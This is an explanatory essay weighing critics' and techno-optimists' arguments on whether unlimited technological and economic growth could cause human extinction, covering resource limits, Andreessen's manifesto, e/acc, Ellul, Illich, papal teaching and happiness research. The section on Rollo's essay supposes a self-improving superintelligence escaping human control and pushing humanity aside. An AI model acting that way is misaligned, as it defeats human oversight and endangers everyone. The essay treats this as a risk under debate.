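# Does unlimited technological growth lead to human extinction? The critics' arguments and the replies

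## What does it mean to say that technological growth leads to extinction?

Technological growth is a sustained increase in what technology can do and in the output it makes possible. It is recent in human history. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the rise in world output since the year 1 at about seven-hundredfold after inflation, most of it after 1700. As output grew, people lived longer and got more schooling, and most governments now treat further growth as a normal policy goal.

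Some critics think that this aim has no sensible stopping point and will sooner or later do great harm. A few think it could end in everyone's death. Techno-optimists disagree. They regard technological growth as the main source of human good and want it to go faster, a view the investor Marc Andreessen set out in a well-known 2023 manifesto. The dispute dates back at least to the early 1970s, when ecological economists made a version of the critics' case about the physical size of the economy. People who worry about AI now make another version, about a machine that nobody can control. Both groups talk about growth and sometimes about extinction, but they often mean different things by these words.

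### What grows

"Growth" can mean an increase in at least three quantities. Throughput is the energy and materials that an economy takes in and later discharges as waste and heat. Output is the value of the goods and services people produce, measured as GDP. Technical capability is what people can do with the tools they have, whether or not they use them much.

The three often rise together, and some critics treat them almost as one. The American economist Herman Daly did the most to develop the idea of a steady-state economy, which holds its population and throughput roughly constant. In *The Economics of the Steady State*, Daly (1974) called national output a value index of the physical flow of throughput. But output can grow faster than throughput, which economists call decoupling. The physicist Tom Murphy, on his blog Do the Math, attributes the gap between economic growth and energy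 growth to efficiency gains and to activities such as finance that do not depend directly on energy. Much of the argument about physical limits depends on how far decoupling can go.

Capability is harder to measure. Daly complained that nobody can measure the "exponential growth" of technology directly, and that people infer it from the growth in production that it allowed. His steady state still lets technology improve, both by maintaining the same stock of goods with less throughput and by getting more use out of that stock. He fixes the stocks of people and goods rather than throughput, which he expects to rise slowly in the long run as ores get poorer. So a person can want throughput to stop growing and technology to keep improving.

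Technological capability can also jump while economic output hardly grows. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that AI could bring economic growth of 30% a year by the end of the decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If Yudkowsky is right, there will be no sign in the economic statistics that extinction is near.

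### What a constant percentage does

Most of these arguments start from a growth rate, and the effects of growth rates are easy to underestimate. A quantity that grows at a fixed yearly rate g doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Each doubling adds as much as the quantity had reached before it.

The growth rate often used in this literature, 2.3% a year, comes from Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). Murphy rounded the historical growth rate of energy use down from 2.9% to 2.3% because the lower rate conveniently gives tenfold growth per century. His dialogue with an economist, Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, uses about 3%, which fits the growth of American energy use since 1650. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers much faster growth. It defines "explosive" growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest previous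 level. It gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century, but cautions against much confidence in that estimate.

| Growth per year | What the rate describes | Time to double | Multiple after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84% | World output, 1750–2023 (Naudé) | 38 years | 6 |
| 2.3% | Energy use, rounded down (Do the Math) | 30 years | 10 |
| 3% | American energy use since 1650 (Resilience) | 23 years | 19 |
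| 30% | Threshold for explosive growth (*Explosive growth from AI automation*) | 2.6 years | about 250 billion |

The number in the bottom right-hand corner, which nobody forecasts, shows that growth at 30% a year could not last long, whatever ended it. Growth at 2.3% a year looks modest by comparison, but it implies a hundredfold increase in two centuries. Whether that matters depends on which quantity is growing. A hundredfold increase in the energy that people release on the Earth's surface would have physical consequences, but the same increase in the value of output might or might not.

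### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

In this report, extinction means the death of all human beings, and collapse means a large, fast and lasting fall in population, output or social organisation that leaves survivors. The difference matters because many of the gloomiest critics of growth predict only collapse. *Two Murphys, Part 1*, a dialogue from Do the Math, describes modernity as a faulty operating system that will "self-terminate" by ignoring ecological limits, but describes the people running it as adaptable and able to live in some other way. This is a forecast of terrible times that human beings survive.

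Naudé's paper shows how easily the end of growth can be confused with the end of civilisation or of humanity. He first says that economic growth will probably halt in far less than 400 years and that humanity will probably end within 13,000. Later he treats the thermodynamic limit behind the 400-year figure as a date by which civilisation may end. He also allows for societies that collapse repeatedly without dying out, but remain too poor ever to leave the planet. The 400-year figure therefore doesn't establish whether growth would kill everyone.

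Existential catastrophe covers extinction and also any permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe, so estimates of it are higher than estimates of the risk of extinction alone. Naudé cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 6 for the coming century in a passage about civilisation going extinct, but the figure is for existential catastrophe. What counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on a judgement about which futures would be a loss. The description of an episode of OVERSHOOT, a podcast critical of growth, accuses longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, of counting anything that obstructs a techno-utopian future as an existential risk, including movements to limit growth. The complaint has some force against anyone who would class a permanent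 end to growth with the death of everyone, but it doesn't apply to the narrower question of whether humans go extinct.

The hazard rate is the chance that extinction happens in a given year, if it has not happened already. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at any time in the period considered. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% per year gives a cumulative risk of about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. In general, a constant hazard rate p gives a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − p)^T over T years, so if p is above zero, extinction becomes nearly certain over a long enough period.

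This argument depends on the risk staying constant. If the same 0.1% yearly risk halved every century, the cumulative risk would never pass about 18%. Naudé applies the constant-rate formula to nuclear war and concludes that humanity's chance of survival tends to zero. But his p is the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange, so his conclusion also requires every exchange to kill everyone, which is a much stronger claim.

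### Four arguments in one essay

The steady-state movement has recently taken up AI, and Dave Rollo's essay *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* is a good example of how critics combine their arguments. Rollo is a policy specialist at the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), an American group that campaigns for Daly's programme. The website Resilience republished the essay on July 9, 2026 as *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI*. "Growthmania" is Daly's old term for the belief that growth can and should continue forever.

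Rollo argues that the pursuit of growth as an end in itself, combined with unrestrained technological advance, has undermined the biosphere and our long-term survival. He calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania" and argues that the same pursuit drives AI companies, because a machine that could replace human labour would bring them enormous returns. Such a machine might then repeatedly improve its own code, getting better at doing so each time, until it was far more intelligent than people and beyond their control. It would need materials and energy, and might push humanity aside as humanity has pushed aside other species. Rollo adds that some technologists want to merge people with machines, which he thinks threatens what makes us human.

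There are four arguments in this, and they need different evidence.

One version of the claim is that the economy will grow until it uses more resources and produces more waste than the Earth can supply and absorb. The natural systems that keep people alive then break down, and people die. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that Daly defended, makes this argument. Whether it is right depends on facts about resources, pollution and heat, and on whether a breakdown could kill even the last survivors.

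The argument from fatal invention is about capability. On this argument, people keep inventing, some inventions are dangerous, and eventually one of them kills everyone. Rollo's uncontrollable superintelligence is the current example, but an engineered disease would also fit. An economy could produce either without increasing its throughput.

Displacement is a separate worry, though Rollo barely distinguishes it. It can happen without any rebellion or explosion. Firms replace workers with machines because the machines are cheaper, and firms that hold back lose out to competitors. People lose their wages, then their influence, and eventually perhaps the land and energy they live on, while output keeps rising. In Rollo's essay, the replacement of labour mostly explains why companies race to build AI, and a superintelligence does the killing later. His comparison with other species is closer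 to displacement, since most of the animals that humans drove out were just in the way. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo has taken the idea to its limit in a thought experiment about an economy that AI runs for itself.

The remaining argument is that growth may fail to serve human life even if it kills no one. Past some point, more output may harm people more than it helps them, or technology may take away things they had reason to value. Daly (1974) gave the clearest version of the first claim in *Steady-State Economics versus Growthmania*. He argued that once the rising marginal costs of physical growth exceed its falling marginal benefits, further growth makes people worse off even if the planet could bear it. He thought this economic limit should determine when growth stops, but that it was also the hardest limit to see, because national accounts add the cost of repairing growth's side effects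 to output instead of subtracting it.

That paper already contains most of these claims. Besides the economic limit, Daly described physical limits, from the laws of thermodynamics, and biological limits, from materials such as DDT and plutonium, to which living things had never adapted. He added social limits: powerful technologies leave a society more exposed to error and sabotage, and the controls needed to guard them may be more repressive than people will tolerate. His list of limits includes exhaustion and something close to fatal invention, but not displacement, the idea that the economy might do perfectly well without us.

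### Whether the arguments fit together

If the exhaustion argument is right, growth must stop because the world will run out of the means to continue it. People who fear a fatal invention or an economy without people worry that growth won't stop soon enough. These fears conflict, and some critics hope that shortages will prevent the other dangers. Michael Harvey, an organisational psychologist and former technology entrepreneur, coined the word "humachination" for the fusion of humans and machines. According to Rollo, Harvey sees an "ironic salvation" in resource constraints, which may cripple the project before it is complete. The publisher's description of his book, in CASSE's *The Age of Humachines Is Listed among Kirkus Reviews’ Best Indie Books*, says that limits to growth "may be the last defense". Brian Czech, CASSE's director, is more confident. His mocking letter to AI, *Dear AI,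 It Never Wasn’t an “Intelligence Economy”*, tells the machines that they will die when the water and electricity stop.

Harvey wants deliberate restraint as well as natural limits. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Age of Humachines*, he calls for a "permanent moratorium on all advanced AI", and a passage from his epilogue that Ware (2026) reproduces in *The Age of Humachines* calls for "the self-discipline to say 'enough is enough'". This is wise, because natural limits can help only if they take effect before the dangerous machine exists. Rollo cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as giving better than even odds that AI will be improving itself by the end of 2028. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would rise by about 6% between July 2026 and then. It is hard to believe that the planet can support today's economy but not one that is 6% larger. A shortage of chips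 or of electricity for data centres could take effect sooner, but companies work hard to get round such shortages. *Limits to AI Growth* (2025) finds that the industry's responses to these limits let scaling continue for a time, while the social and environmental damage falls on others. One reader of Rollo's essay had hoped that scarce energy would save us but gave up the idea because "it is all moving too fast".

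A critic can make both arguments without directly contradicting themselves by presenting them as a dilemma, in which growth either runs into physical limits and ends badly or escapes them and leads to something worse. That is a reasonable form of argument, but the surer someone is that resources will soon run out, the less they should fear a long boom in AI, and vice versa, so nobody can justify holding both fears at full strength. This tension is easy to miss when the two risks are discussed separately. Energy Humanities' *The Energized Enclosure of AI* complains that people in AI often warn about the end of civilisation but rarely consider the natural resources their systems consume.

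### Growth or particular technologies

Any of these arguments could show that something is dangerous without showing that growth is. Naudé's formula for nuclear war, for example, contains a yearly chance and a number of years, but no growth rate. If the world economy stopped growing tomorrow and the warheads stayed where they are, the formula would give the same result. It supports getting rid of nuclear weapons. To turn it into a case against growth, one would have to show that growth raises the yearly chance, or that growth adds new dangers as fast as people deal with the old ones.

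The same question applies to Rollo's argument. He accepts that narrow AI, the kind that reads scans or predicts the shapes of proteins, already brings great benefits. His own city, Bloomington in Indiana, has passed a resolution for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would match humans in every cognitive domain. If such a moratorium worked everywhere and the rest of the economy kept growing safely, the danger would have come from that one technology rather than from growth itself. Rollo would presumably reply that the pursuit of returns will lead people to build one dangerous technology after another. He may be right, and in that case the danger does lie in growth without a stopping point. But he also names a geopolitical arms race as a cause of the rush to AI, and two states can run an arms race even if their economies are stagnant.

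## Does ever more technology make human life better?

Herman Daly thought that growth could leave people worse off long before it threatened their survival. Techno-optimists, by contrast, think that most of what is good in modern life came from growth, and that more growth will cure most of what is bad. They usually don't distinguish the claim that technology has greatly improved human life from the claim that more technology will always improve it. The evidence for the first claim is very strong. Most critics accept it, at least in part, and dispute the second.

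### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) says that societies, like sharks, "grow or die". He argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. He says that rich countries are losing population and grants that resource use has "sharp limits, both real and political", which leaves technology as the only source that can last forever. Since he also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", he concludes that people should develop technology as fast as they can.

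He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply that by 1,000, using nuclear fission and later fusion. At tenfold per century, close to the historical rate, the multiplication alone would take 300 years. He thinks the world's population could "quite easily" reach 50 billion. He also wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". Growth on this scale is hard to reconcile with his remark about the limits of natural resources, unless he expects technology to remove those limits.

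He answers the complaint that the rich keep the gains by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and everyone else gets the rest. The finding is important, but Nordhaus worked from productivity statistics, which leave out the harm a product does to people who neither make nor buy it.

Andreessen's largest hopes are for AI, which he calls "a universal problem solver". He thinks that it could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, and that any slowing of AI will therefore cause deaths. He calls it "a form of murder" to let people die because someone prevented the AI that could have saved them. His list of enemy ideas includes sustainability, the precautionary principle, the limits of growth and existential risk. He has not withdrawn any of these claims, and on January 1, 2026 his firm,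 a16z, reposted the podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

Andreessen's murder charge assumes, without defending either claim, that the delayed AI would have saved those people and that rushing it would not kill others. Any deaths a rushed system causes must be weighed against the deaths it prevents. OnlySky's *The blind, dangerous enthusiasm of a 'Techno-Optimist'*, a critical reply from a secular website, points out that a communist who believes the revolution will end all suffering could equally blame anyone who delays it for the suffering in the meantime. The same argument works for any cause if one assumes that the cause will succeed.

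The economics writer Noah Smith gives a much more modest version in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He thinks technological progress is usually good for humanity, mainly because people should have as much choice as possible and technology tends to give them more. He presents this as a moral intuition that he can't prove with facts. His position is easier to defend than the manifesto because "usually" leaves room for exceptions and because he would let people choose to have fewer children, whereas Andreessen counts "depopulation" among his enemies.

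### What has improved, and what improved it

Andreessen gives few figures, but the available data support him. Historical demographers estimate that around 1800 more than 40% of children died before their fifth birthday. United Nations estimates put the share at about 9% in 1990 and under 4% in 2023. Worldwide life expectancy was about 30 years in 1800 and is now about 73. The number of people in extreme poverty, by the World Bank's current line of $3 a day, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to roughly 800 million in 2025, while the world's population grew by nearly 3 billion.

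Longer lives came partly from higher output and partly from new capabilities. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development*, the demographer Samuel Preston (1975) compared income and life expectancy across countries in the 1930s and the 1960s. People in richer countries lived longer in both decades, but life expectancy at a given real income was much higher in the 1960s. Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the worldwide gain. The rest came from things a country could get without first becoming rich, such as vaccines, insecticides, antibiotics and knowledge of hygiene. Costa Ricans today live at least as long as Americans on about a third of the income.

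This supports the techno-optimists' case for technology but slightly weakens their case for growth. It suggests that a society can have most of the gain in health without output near American levels, let alone a thousand times the energy. But it still needs vaccines, and rich countries with large research budgets have developed most of them.

Poverty is different, because a family on $2 a day needs more income whatever else it gets. Most of the fall in poverty since 1990 was in fast-growing Asian economies, above all China. OnlySky calls poverty a choice that rich nations could end with fairer taxes and more redistribution. Rich nations could certainly do far more, but growth has lifted a billion people out of poverty, which redistribution between countries has never done.

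OnlySky makes a stronger case with a different list. Citizens overthrew absolute monarchy, abolished slavery, won votes for women and ended apartheid by rebelling, fighting, boycotting and making laws. One can reply that printing presses and railways helped them, and that a richer society can more easily treat people decently. But these technologies did not determine the outcome, since governments also used them for censorship and conquest. So the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth" is false, although many good things do come from growth.

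### The universe's supposed preference

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) gives Andreessen's programme a foundation in physics. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, "Beff Jezos", whom *Forbes* later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, introduced the movement in a tweet in May 2022. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

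Jezos and bayeslord start from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an outside source of energy may settle into forms that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and converts more of it into entropy. They then extend this reasoning to life and the economy. Living things capture energy and copy themselves, and intelligence lets them find more of it. Firms and states compete for resources, and capitalism sends those resources to whichever firms and states are most useful to civilisation. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up, and add that they have no particular allegiance to biological life as its carrier.

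A physicist could object to the first inference. England's work concerns driven physical systems, and the theorem behind it compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. It doesn't show whether a civilisation with more power stations is more likely than one with fewer. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine the speed of a process, which is what accelerationists care about.

Even if the physics were right, it would give nobody a reason to help dissipate energy. A reader of the *Notes* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nitrogen and phosphorus will nourish new life, in keeping with the will of the universe. That would be a terrible doctor, even if the chemistry were right. The dissipation of energy also doesn't single out the futures that accelerationists like, since a library fire converts free energy into entropy much faster than readers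 do.

The authors have a better argument about variety. They cite Fisher's theorem from population genetics, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. By analogy, a society in which many people try many things will find good ideas faster than one that a few planners control with crude models. There is much truth in this, and it explains a good part of the progress in Andreessen's list. But selection works by discarding failures, so it needs a population that survives them. A thousand firms can try a thousand kinds of battery, and the bad ones go bankrupt. If one firm's experiment killed everybody, nobody would be left to learn from it. The argument therefore supports free experiment only with technologies whose failures stay local.

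### Ellul and the choice of ends

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean every rationally developed method that is the most efficient available in its field. The term covers advertising, administration and military planning as well as machines.

Ellul argued, roughly, that when people compare two methods by their measurable results, the more efficient one wins, and there is nothing left to choose. Anyone who keeps the slower method loses to a competitor. Each new technique also causes problems that require further techniques, and makes still others possible, so the total keeps growing without anybody having decided that it should. Eventually people adopt the goals that their methods serve well. A hospital manager who can measure bed turnover exactly but patient comfort only vaguely, for example, will tend to manage bed turnover.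 In this sense, Ellul thought, technique comes to choose its own ends. He meant that people under competitive pressure stop asking what the machines are for, not that the machines have a will.

If Ellul is right, Smith's argument from choice is weaker, because each new option may come with pressure to take it. In an experiment reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok for a month. The students wanted $59 on average if their fellow students kept their accounts, but they were willing to pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, give it up together. The second answer suggests that many of them used TikTok because the others did and would have preferred a world without it, even though the first answer alone would imply that TikTok made them better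 off.

The result concerns students and one kind of product, so it doesn't generalise to vaccines. But it shows that wide adoption is weak evidence of benefit when the disadvantage of abstaining depends on what others do.

The obvious objection to Ellul is that societies do refuse technologies. OnlySky lists leaded petrol, asbestos insulation, radium watches and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, all of which people once welcomed and later gave up. Ellul could answer that chemists had substitutes for CFCs, so one technique displaced another. That answer works less well for human cloning, which no state has built a programme for, because this restraint didn't depend on having a better alternative. If Ellul's defenders treat every refusal as one technique displacing another, no event could count against him. It is better to read him as describing a strong pressure that law and collective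 agreement can sometimes overcome.

On this reading, Ellul has not shown that technological growth makes life worse. A population could live longer and suffer less while having less say over its own direction. Whether it would be better off overall depends on how much self-direction is worth, and Ellul's readers will disagree about that.

### Illich's car

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, argued that a tool can grow to a scale at which it starts to defeat its own purpose, a claim that one can check with arithmetic. His best-known example, in *Energy and Equity* (1974), is the car.

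Illich estimated that the typical American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. This included time spent driving, idling and parking, as well as working to pay for the car, its fuel, insurance, taxes and fines. For those hours he travelled 7,500 miles, which works out to 4.7 miles an hour, the speed of a brisk walk. Illich wrote that people in countries without a transport industry managed the same speed on foot and spent 3% to 8% of their society's time on travel, compared with 28% in America.

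The method is sensible, since earning money takes time, but the total of 1,600 hours looks too high. Driving 7,500 miles at 25 miles an hour takes 300 hours. Most of the other 1,300 must then be paid work, which would be nearly two thirds of a full-time working year. But American households have usually spent a fifth or less of their budgets on all transport.

One can redo Illich's sum with better inputs. If v is the driving speed, c the cost per mile and w the take-home wage per hour, each mile takes 1/v hours of driving and c/w hours of work. The effective speed is therefore 1 / (1/v + c/w). Suppose a driver averages 30 miles an hour and pays 80 cents a mile, about what a new car costs an American today. On a take-home wage of $40 an hour, the effective speed is about 19 miles an hour. At $20 it is about 14, and at $10 it is about 9, which is slower than an ordinary cyclist. Illich's conclusion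 roughly holds for poor drivers but fails for well-paid ones. Rising wages also make the car faster by his own measure, which he did not expect.

Illich also argued, independently of this calculation, that cars change the places people travel through. Once most people drive, shops and jobs move further apart, and people who would rather walk no longer can. He called this a radical monopoly, meaning that a product removes the alternatives to itself. Travel surveys going back to Yacov Zahavi's work in the 1970s give him some support, because they find that people in very different places spend a little over an hour a day travelling. On the whole, people with faster vehicles seem to have travelled further and saved little time. They did gain from this, for example through larger houses and a wider choice of jobs, but the benefits were much smaller than the car's speed would suggest, and people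 who couldn't drive were often worse off.

Illich thought that other institutions had crossed the same threshold. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he wrote that medicine began to do new harm in the mid-1950s. The evidence on medicine is against him. American life expectancy rose from just under 70 in 1955 to more than 78 in 2023, despite a long stagnation, and a good part of the gain came from treating and preventing heart disease. Some tools do defeat themselves at some size, but this is not a general law, so each case has to be examined. Illich also wanted some kinds of better technology. He praised the bicycle, a product of precise industrial engineering, for moving a person several times faster than walking on less energy.

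### The popes against the "technocratic paradigm"

Pope Francis brought several of these themes into Catholic teaching. In the encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), he expressed gratitude for progress in medicine, engineering and communications but criticized the "technocratic paradigm", a habit of approaching everything, including other people, as formless material to control and use. He thought this habit made unlimited growth look plausible, and said the idea of such growth rests on "the lie that there is an infinite supply of the earth's goods". He also called for some parts of the world to accept decreased growth so that others could grow.

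Few economists would say that Francis's sentence about the lie describes them. They generally count on decoupling, which doesn't require an infinite supply of anything. His criticism applies much more strongly to Andreessen's thousandfold increase in energy than to a forecast of 2% GDP growth. His moral point doesn't depend on the physics, though, because a person who treats a forest only as timber has missed something about it even if the timber will never run out.

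Two Vatican offices applied the same teaching to AI in *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025). They insisted that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, and warned against judging people by what they can do, as one judges a machine. They also wrote that the existential risk some researchers see in machines capable of large-scale destruction "demands serious attention". Andreessen, by contrast, includes this risk in his list of demoralising ideas.

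Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is about "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. Leo signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the founding document of modern Catholic teaching on labour and capital. According to a summary on the website Commbox, he says that technology is not inherently evil but is "never neutral", because the people who design, fund, regulate and use it shape its character. He takes up Francis's warning about the technocratic paradigm and asks people to build for the common good.

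If technology takes on the character of the people behind it, as Leo argues, then better people with better rules could produce better technology, and more of it might be welcome. Ellul, by contrast, thought that changing the people would change very little, because competition would push their successors towards the same methods. Leo's position supports regulating and redirecting technological growth, but it doesn't by itself support ending it.

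### Becker and Ćirković

While the popes worry about a widespread way of thinking, Adam Becker, a science journalist with a background in physics, criticises particular people. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks the futures that Silicon Valley's billionaires and their favourite thinkers promise, including superintelligent AI and cities in space. Becker thinks these futures are mostly impossible and that believing in them does harm now. He argues that humanity's greatest problems are social rather than the result of scarce resources or a lack of technology, so more energy or more "intelligence" is unlikely to solve them.

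In *The penalty of Adams*, a furious reply to Becker, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), who has worked on existential risk for many years, accuses him of contradicting himself. He argues that Becker can't call superintelligence a fantasy and also demand strict regulation to stop companies from building it, which would be like insuring against vampires and witches. Nor can Becker say that people will never leave the Earth and also complain that space settlement will drain money from better causes.

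The claims in each pair are consistent. People can waste a great deal of money on a project that is bound to fail. Companies can also do damage while pursuing an unreachable goal, through the data centres they build and the unready products they sell. In Ćirković's own example, witches with magic powers never existed, but belief in them led people to kill tens of thousands of their neighbours. Becker would be inconsistent if he demanded regulation because a superintelligence might kill everyone, but that doesn't seem to be his reason.

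Ćirković makes a stronger argument against the division between social and technological problems. He quotes the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who called technology "the active human interface with the material world", and suggests that what Becker calls social solutions are also part of technology. A legal code or a public health service does look like something people invented to solve a problem. But this broad definition doesn't help Andreessen. If laws and tax systems count as technology, then a carbon tax, a ban on leaded petrol and a moratorium on AI are all technological progress, and "more technology" can no longer mean more chips and power stations with fewer rules.

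Becker and Ćirković also disagree about Mars as a refuge. Becker says that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were coming, he would rather stay on Earth than move to a Mars base like the one Elon Musk plans. He argues that the impact might kill nearly everyone on Earth, but everyone on Mars would certainly die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković replies that any settlement will depend on Earth at first but can become independent later, and that starting sooner would end this dependence sooner. Both may be right, but about different centuries, because a base offers no protection against extinction until it can survive without help. Nobody knows how long that would take.

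In the same essay, Ćirković discusses Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), which treats people who would welcome human extinction for nature's sake and people who want to improve on the human form as two branches of one revolt. Ćirković rejects the comparison. He argues that new forms of life need not wipe out old ones, since bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved. He adds that if everyone took Kirsch's advice and simply tried to stay human, climate change would continue and a fanatic could still get hold of existing weapons. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks halting progress would be safe. The bacteria example is less reassuring, because most species that have ever lived are extinct, and a general tendency for old forms to survive doesn't guarantee that any particular one will.

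### Does the study of extinction share the outlook?

Ćirković calls the study of existential risk the foundation of all thinking about the future. In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a Cambridge dissertation in political thought, Hecker (2018) argues that the field shares the outlook it should question.

Hecker starts from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that modern technology is above all a way of seeing everything only as "standing reserve", or stock waiting to be used. Seen this way, the Rhine is a supply of water pressure for a power station. Heidegger thought that the ordinary view of technology as a neutral tool keeps people seeing the world like this. If a tool is neutral, any harm must come from careless or malicious users or from poor design. The remedy is then always better control, which requires more technology, and the cycle repeats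 without end.

According to Hecker, existential risk researchers closely fit this description. They often call a technology "dual-use", meaning that people can use it for good or harm, which treats the technology itself as neutral. They also turn natural dangers into technological ones. Hecker quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that people who once froze to death on top of the materials for a fire died of ignorance. By the same reasoning, an asteroid strike is a failure to build a deflection system in time. The future of humanity then looks like an engineering problem, and Hecker says that "future of humanity" and "future of technology" come to mean the same thing.

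This explains why many people in the field fear technology more than anyone else does and still expect it to rescue them, and why they can sharply criticise the direction of progress without asking whether progress is the right frame. Hecker adds that a wish to survive is enough to make them think this way, even without a dream of utopia.

Hecker explains why Heidegger is nonetheless a poor guide to extinction. Heidegger thought that nuclear weapons and mechanised farming had the same essence, and he took little interest in the difference between them. Jürgen Habermas called this habit "abstraction by essentialization". Heidegger even treated the fear of catastrophe as another case of technological thinking. But if everyone dies, nobody will be left to see the Rhine at all, so anyone who values another way of seeing it has good reason to want humanity to survive. Hecker therefore turns to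 two of Heidegger's students, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who kept much of his criticism but also took the bomb seriously as a political danger.

Heidegger's criticism is useful to researchers in the field as a warning against a bias. People who treat every danger as a design problem may not notice that they could decline to build the technology, or that a treaty would cost less than a technical defence. But the criticism doesn't show that any particular technical remedy is a mistake. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, and the method works regardless of its engineers' philosophy of technology. The criticism isn't an argument against caution either. On Heidegger's terms, even a total ban on a dangerous technology would count as technological behaviour if its supporters had arrived at it by calculating risks, so the label is too broad to guide decisions.

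### Income and happiness

Philosophers can argue about what makes a life good without asking people about their own lives, but economists have been asking them since the 1970s, mostly about income.

The economist Richard Easterlin started the debate in 1974 with *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* Using surveys from 19 countries, he found that within a country richer people were happier on average than poorer people. Yet Americans as a whole became no happier between 1946 and 1970, although their incomes rose a great deal. He argued that people judge their income against that of others, so nobody moves ahead when everyone's income rises together. In *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (2010), Easterlin and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries, some of them poor or formerly communist, and found no significant relation between economic growth and happiness over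 periods of ten years or more.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, disputed Easterlin's conclusion using much larger international surveys. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction rises with income about as much between countries as within them. They found no income above which this relation disappears. In their view, Easterlin saw no effect because the early data were too weak to show one.

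The relation they found between income and wellbeing is logarithmic, and this matters more than the dispute over whether wellbeing ever stops rising with income. If W is wellbeing and Y is income, then W = a + b ln Y, so every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. Going from $1,000 a year to $2,000 adds as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, and an extra $1,000 adds about 35 times as much for a person on $1,000 as for a person on $50,000.

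In Stevenson and Wolfers' data, a doubling of income is associated with a rise in life satisfaction of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Real income per person in the United States has more than doubled since the early 1970s, but Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that American surveys show no such rise in happiness. They consider America an exception, perhaps because of rising inequality, while Easterlin considers it typical. The data don't settle the matter, because income doubles so rarely when growth is slow and national happiness changes so little.

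A related argument was about whether individuals' happiness stops rising above a certain income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness in the United States levelled off at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no levelling off in over 1.7 million reports from about 33,000 employed Americans, who used a phone app to record how they felt at random moments. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) reanalysed the data in *Income and Emotional Well-being*, with Mellers as the neutral party. They found that happiness stopped rising at about $100,000, but only among the least happy people, roughly a fifth of the sample. For most people it kept rising steadily with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000. They attributed the 2010 result to Kahneman and Deaton's questions, which could detect misery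 but couldn't distinguish contented people from very happy ones.

So the popular belief that money stops mattering at a modest income is wrong. But this study compares people with different incomes at one time, so it doesn't show what happens when everyone gets richer together, which is what growth means and what Easterlin was asking about. It also can't rule out that being cheerful helps people earn more.

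Post-growth researchers, who want rich countries to pursue wellbeing within ecological limits instead of higher GDP, draw a stronger conclusion. Giorgos Kallis, Jason Hickel, Daniel O'Neill and colleagues reviewed their field in *Post-growth: the science of wellbeing within planetary boundaries* (*The Lancet Planetary Health*, 2025). They argue that in rich countries GDP is only weakly connected to social outcomes, and that good public services and more equal incomes could support high wellbeing with much less energy and material. They rely partly on comparisons between countries and partly on economic models in which output stops growing while employment and public services hold up.

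Costa Rica's example supports the comparison. The models are weaker evidence, because no rich country has tried such a policy and a model's results depend on what its builders assume about people's behaviour. The reviewers are also leading advocates of the position they review. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh (2024), in *Reviewing studies of degrowth*, examined 561 publications and judged that almost 90% offered opinion rather than analysis. Kallis and colleagues themselves call the politics of the transition an open question.

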